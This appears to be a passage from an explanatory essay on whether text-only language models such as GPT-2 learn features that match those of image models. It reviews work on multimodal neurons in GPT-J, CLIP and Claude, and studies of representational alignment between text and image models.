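Mirroring a photograph of a dog facing left gives an ordinary photograph of a dog facing right, so image models have a reason to learn features in mirrored pairs. GPT-2 has little reason to learn a reversed copy of a neuron that responds to "for example", because reversing an English sentence rarely produces another English sentence.

GPT-2 and vision transformers also handle position differently. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* found that a vision transformer learns a two-dimensional layout from photographs, with more similar position embeddings for patches that are close together or in the same row or column. GPT-2's positions form a single line, and its causal mask lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Badger's images show the effect of applying this mask to picture patches, with most of the changes near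 the top left.

The mask also determines where a feature can appear. In "The bank of the river flooded", GPT-2's activations at "bank" can't depend on "river", so a neuron for riverbanks could only respond at "river" or later. In a vision transformer, a patch that shows part of a dog's ear can use information from patches on every side. This is why an activation map can outline an object in a photograph, as it did for the gravel, while the coloured tokens in a GPT-2 viewer often mark where a phrase becomes recognisable.

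The causal mask also rules out some neurons that would otherwise be natural. GPT-2 medium has neurons that respond to a comma in the previous position, but it can't have neurons that respond to a comma in the next position, only ones that help predict it. BERT reads text in both directions, so it could have both kinds. Comparing its MLP neurons with GPT-2's would help show which of these differences from image models come from the mask and which come from language itself.

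## Whether text-only models hold features that match images

GPT-2 and InceptionV1 can't process the same input, so finding shared features requires a way to connect the two models. One way is to train a small adapter that converts an image model's output into vectors a text model can process.

### Neurons that turn photographs into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a system that connects an image model, BEIT, to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and the same type of MLP neuron as GPT-2. GPT-J had been trained only on text, and BEIT only on images. Both models then stayed fixed while the adapter between them, a single linear layer, was trained on captioned images.

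BEIT divides a picture into 196 patches and represents each as 1,024 numbers. The adapter multiplies each patch's numbers by a matrix to get 4,096 numbers, the width of GPT-J's residual stream. GPT-J then processes the 196 vectors, followed by the words "A picture of", and generates a caption.

To find the neurons involved, the researchers took the first noun in the caption and gave every neuron a score at every patch:

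score = neuron's value before GELU × derivative of the noun's logit with respect to that value

The score is high if the neuron is strongly active and a change in its value would greatly affect the noun's logit. For example, a value of 2 and a derivative of 0.01 give a score of 0.02, which is roughly how much the logit would fall if the neuron's value were zero. The researchers then read each high-scoring neuron's output weights as a list of words it promotes, as others have done for GPT-2.

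Neuron 2019 in layer 14 is their clearest example. It activates on the parts of photographs that show horses, and it promotes the words "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". GPT-J has 28 layers, and most of the high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10.

Many of the neurons matched the images less clearly. For one image, the ten highest-scoring neurons included some that promote words for birds, aircraft, boats, insects, whales and satellites, nearly all at the same patch. Only half of the high-scoring neurons passed a readability filter, which required at least seven of the top ten tokens to be English words of three letters or more.

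The neurons' words matched the images better than chance. On CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well text matches an image, they averaged 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the researchers paired them with the wrong images. GPT-J's full captions scored only slightly higher, at 23.62, but this comparison favours the neurons because their average uses the best-scoring neuron for each image, while each image has only one caption.

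### Tests of selectivity and effect

A neuron could promote "horses" and still be active all over every photograph. The researchers therefore mapped each neuron's activations at the 196 patches and compared its most active region with human-drawn outlines of objects. To score the match, they divided the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover together. In all 12 object categories tested, the selected neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers did.

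The researchers also used one set of photographs to choose 20 neurons for each of ten ImageNet categories, then measured those neurons' activations on a second set. The neurons were most active on the category they were chosen for. This is good evidence of selectivity, since the second set played no part in the choice.

Ablating the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons for an image, about 1.4 per cent of those in GPT-J, cut the probability of the noun by 80 per cent on average. Removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. For one photograph, GPT-J's caption was "a man and his horse". Removing the top 100 neurons changed the caption to "the soldiers on the road", while removing random neurons left it unchanged.

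A large effect was partly to be expected, because the researchers had ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that same noun. The experiment also removes neurons in groups, so its causal evidence is for groups. The highest score in their published examples is about 0.02. If that estimate is right, removing the neuron at that patch would lower the odds of the noun by only about 2 per cent, so the horse neuron alone may matter little to a caption.

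### What the adapter contributes

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation from image patches into words happens inside GPT-J, not in the adapter. They looked up the five tokens nearest to each of the adapter's output vectors. For a photograph of a snowboarder, one patch gave "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Across 1,000 images, the tokens nearest to the adapter's vectors matched the pictures no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors, with CLIPScores of 19.17 and 19.22. Nouns from human descriptions scored 27.89.

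The evidence only partly supports that conclusion. Optimised embeddings can make a language model predict a chosen word even when their nearest tokens are nonsense, so an adapter could also learn vectors that activate GPT-J's neurons for "horse" without being close to the token " horse". The adapter was trained to make GPT-J produce the right captions, which rewarded such vectors.

The adapter's roughly 4.2 million weights give it considerable freedom. Suppose BEIT represents 500 kinds of object as 500 directions, none of which is a combination of the others. A linear map can send each direction to any target, so it could connect horses with GPT-J's horse neuron even if the two models arranged the objects in completely different ways. The experiment shows that BEIT's output contains information about horses that a linear map can use, and that GPT-J has neurons that can turn it into words.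 It doesn't show that BEIT has a horse neuron, or that the two models' representations would match without the captions used to train the adapter.

The tests also used photographs as input throughout, so they do not show whether ordinary sentences about horses activate neuron 2019. That matters for calling it a shared feature.

### The same eyes in drawings, code and prose

Another approach is to write a picture as text. ASCII art is a picture made of typed characters. SVG, a format for web graphics, describes a picture as a list of shapes, such as a black circle with a given centre and radius.

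Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer to study how Anthropic's Claude models process ASCII and SVG drawings. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one latent was active on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles that form an SVG face's eyes, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. The drawings contained no comments or labels that could have identified the eyes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, latents for eyes, mouths and noses were active on both an SVG dog and the ASCII face.

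The "eyes" latent depends on context. An "@" on its own doesn't activate it, but two do if the lines above have started to outline a head. An SVG circle activates it only after another circle has established the face. When the researchers moved the eyes to the start of the file, the activation disappeared, as expected in a model that can't use later tokens. The latents also made mistakes that a person might make. When the researchers moved the real mouth elsewhere in the code, a "mouth" latent was most active on the dog's rounded red collar.

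The researchers also steered Sonnet 4.5 by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations while it wrote. They asked the model for an SVG face similar to a smiling example. Negative steering on a latent that promotes "smile" produced a frown, and steering about half as strongly produced a straight mouth. Steering on the same latent also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Steering on a "cat" latent added ears and whiskers. Steering worked better with latents that promote a word than with latents that respond to it.

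Anthropic asks readers to treat these informal results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Tarng and colleagues don't report whether the models had also been trained on images, but both probably had been, since Anthropic offers them as models that accept images. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether training on text alone would have produced these latents.

The input was also text in every case. The latents connect three ways of writing about an eye, but comparing them with an eye detector in InceptionV1 still means comparing labels. SVG would allow a stricter test, because a language model can read the file as text and an image model can process the rendered picture. A researcher could move or recolour each shape and check whether the activations of the text latent and the image neuron increase and decrease together.

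### CLIP's neurons for pictures and written words

CLIP's training encourages it to share features between images and text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes CLIP neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. The Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in the next-to-last layer of one version of CLIP, responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings, and to the word "spider". The paper contrasts such neurons with neuron 483 of InceptionV1, which responds to people's faces in photographs but not significantly to drawings of faces.

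The neuron is in the part of CLIP that processes images, so it can respond to the word only when the word appears in an image, for example on a sign. It therefore connects pictures of spiders with pictures of writing, and it never receives text tokens like those GPT-2 processes.

CLIP's training on captions explains the connection well. If a photograph of a spider and a photograph of a poster that reads "SPIDER" both have captions about spiders, training pushes CLIP to represent them alike. Even so, some of CLIP's learned features are mainly visual and some are mainly linguistic, while others combine the two. CLIP is therefore a useful upper reference for how much GPT-2 and InceptionV1 might share, since they had no captions to connect them.

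### Comparing neighbours in a set of captioned pictures

We can test whether two models represent the same things as similar, without looking for matching neurons. We give an image model a set of pictures and a text model their captions, then list each item's nearest neighbours in each model. The alignment score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all items.

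Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures and two neighbours for each:

| Item | Nearest by picture | Nearest by caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, tennis ball | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Lemon | tennis ball, dog | cat, dog | 0.5 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, dog | dog, cat | 0.5 |

The average score is 0.7. The image model places the lemon near the tennis ball because both are round and yellow, while the text model places the ball near the dog because dogs chase balls. The score is less impressive than it looks, because with only four other items to choose from, two random lists would share half their entries on average. The lemon scores 0.5 only because the dog is on both models' lists, and it is there only because no similar items were left.

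*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to captioned pictures from Wikipedia. It found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with image models, and that better image models also aligned more closely with language models. From this and other evidence, the paper proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

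They also offered a reason why it might happen. Some training methods lead to vectors whose similarity reflects how often two things occur together:

similarity of a and b = log(P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))) + constant

Suppose one scene in 100 contains a boat, one in 50 contains the sea, and eight in 1,000 contain both. Boats and the sea then occur together 40 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 40 is 3.7. If photographs and sentences both recorded every scene completely, a model trained on either would learn this number. In a real example, Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from language models as from how often colours occur together in photographs, and both arrangements resembled human perception.

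Real captions leave things out, though. If writers mention the sea in only a quarter of the captions for scenes with both a boat and the sea, because the boat makes the sea obvious, a text model might learn from different frequencies than an image model does. Huh and colleagues accept that such losses limit how closely models can agree. They found closer agreement with more detailed captions, which fits this explanation.

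The scores were also low. The highest was 0.16 out of 1, so the two models typically shared one or two of each item's ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 pictures in this experiment. The researchers left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) treats the existence of shared structure, its growth and its accuracy as separate hypotheses. Only the first is necessary for the question about GPT-2's features.

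### How much of the alignment survives

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures rise by chance when vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances for a high score, while a 48-layer model and a 24-layer model give 1,152.

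Their correction is to shuffle the captions many times, so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and find the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed. Then:

corrected score = (score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. If a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, the corrected score is 0.2. A larger model might score 0.46 with a threshold of 0.325, which also gives 0.2, so the apparent improvement would be an artefact of the model's size.

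Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason for caution about CKA. It compares language models with one another and reports a higher CKA score for untrained models (0.864) than for trained ones (0.612).

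A more serious objection is that the two models' nearest neighbours may overlap largely because the set is small. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a car's ten nearest neighbours may simply be the only other vehicles. In a much larger set, its neighbours in the image model can be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the text model are captions about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the set while keeping ten neighbours per item. The score for the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the measure still worked.

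When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of all items, so that it grew with the set, the score for text and images stayed stable. This is a much looser standard, because in a set of 15 million it allows 150,000 neighbours, enough to include most kinds of vehicle. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

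Their results on ImageNet make the division look less clear. They compared how the models ranked the distances between items, first across the whole collection and then within single categories, such as one breed of dog. Agreement between text and image models was 51 to 58 per cent of that between two image models across the collection, and 77 to 85 per cent within categories. If the models disagreed only about details, we would expect the second figure to be lower. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

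The two sides also disagree about whether language models still align better with images as they improve on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Koepke and colleagues, using the original captions, found that recent models no longer do. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Caption quality may explain much of this disagreement. Herbst and colleagues agree, however, that alignment between text and image models remains well below alignment between models of the same kind.

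### Similar geometry without matching neurons

Two models could align perfectly without having the same neurons because, as with the copies of AlexNet, networks can represent the same information along different directions. If one model's vectors were a rotated version of the other's, every item would have the same neighbours and the alignment score would be 1, even if no neuron in one model matched a neuron in the other.

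Conversely, two models can share a neuron without placing the same concepts close together. Suppose each model has two neurons, and the first responds only to horses. In the image model, the neurons' activations are (1, 5) for a horse, (0, 5) for a zebra and (0, 0) for a stable. In the text model, they are (1, 5) for a horse, (0, 0) for a zebra and (0, 5) for a stable. The horse neurons match perfectly, but the horse's nearest neighbour is the zebra in the image model and the stable in the text model. A few shared neurons among thousands could easily have no visible effect on an alignment score.

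Inferring features from these scores has a more basic problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar structure doesn't settle what a representation is about, and that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations. If photographs of cows usually show grass and captions about cows usually mention farms, two models could group the same items for different reasons.

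### Matching directions and latents

A more direct approach is to compare individual directions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the vectors that most increase a language model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later, with the vectors that most favour each category in an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on a subset of the words, approximately aligned the two sets of vectors.

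This is stronger evidence than the success of a linear adapter. A rotation can't move "horse" without moving every other word in the same way, so it works only if the two models already have similar angles between their vectors. The researchers also took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the patches of a picture inside a model that handles both images and text. This changed the object the second model named, but only in the part of the picture where they had added the vector.

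The second model was trained on images and text together, so its patches may already have resembled text representations. The vectors also provide more information about how a model arrives at a word than about what activates a particular neuron. They are therefore good evidence for shared directions related to nameable things, but they wouldn't reveal a text counterpart to a curve detector.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for shared features without relying on the original neurons. When they extracted latents for objects and their attributes, these latents often aligned better across text and images than the models' full activations did. This supports the idea that some of what the models share consists of interpretable features. However, the comparison was between sets of latents, so it doesn't establish that a given latent, such as one for horses, has a counterpart in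 the other model.

Matching latents one by one would require running both models on many captioned pictures and correlating each image latent's activation on the picture with each text latent's activation on the caption. Incomplete captions would hide real matches. Suppose 20 of 100 photographs show grass but only five of their captions mention it. An image latent that fired on exactly those 20 photographs and a text latent that fired on exactly those five captions would have a correlation of only 0.46. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that alignment depends on the inputs as well as the models. A fair search would need detailed captions, shuffled picture-caption pairs as a control and, as with any comparison of latents, several autoencoders trained for each model.

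### What applies to GPT-2

The evidence for individual features comes mainly from GPT-J and Claude, and the studies of whole representations used model families such as BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The closest experiment on GPT-2 is Badger's, which used image patches. It showed that information about a picture can pass through the model, but it did not show that any of the model's neurons detects an object.

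GPT-2 plausibly has neurons like those in GPT-J, because both models learned from text and have the same kind of MLP layer. Alignment between whole representations is weaker evidence for GPT-2, because if better language models align better with images, GPT-2 small should be near the bottom of the range.

Repeating the GPT-J experiment on GPT-2 small would take little compute, because an adapter from BEIT needs only about 790,000 weights. Researchers could then compare the neurons it activates with those that respond to sentences about the same objects. A second adapter, trained on an image model with random weights, would show how much of the match could come from the captions and the adapter alone.
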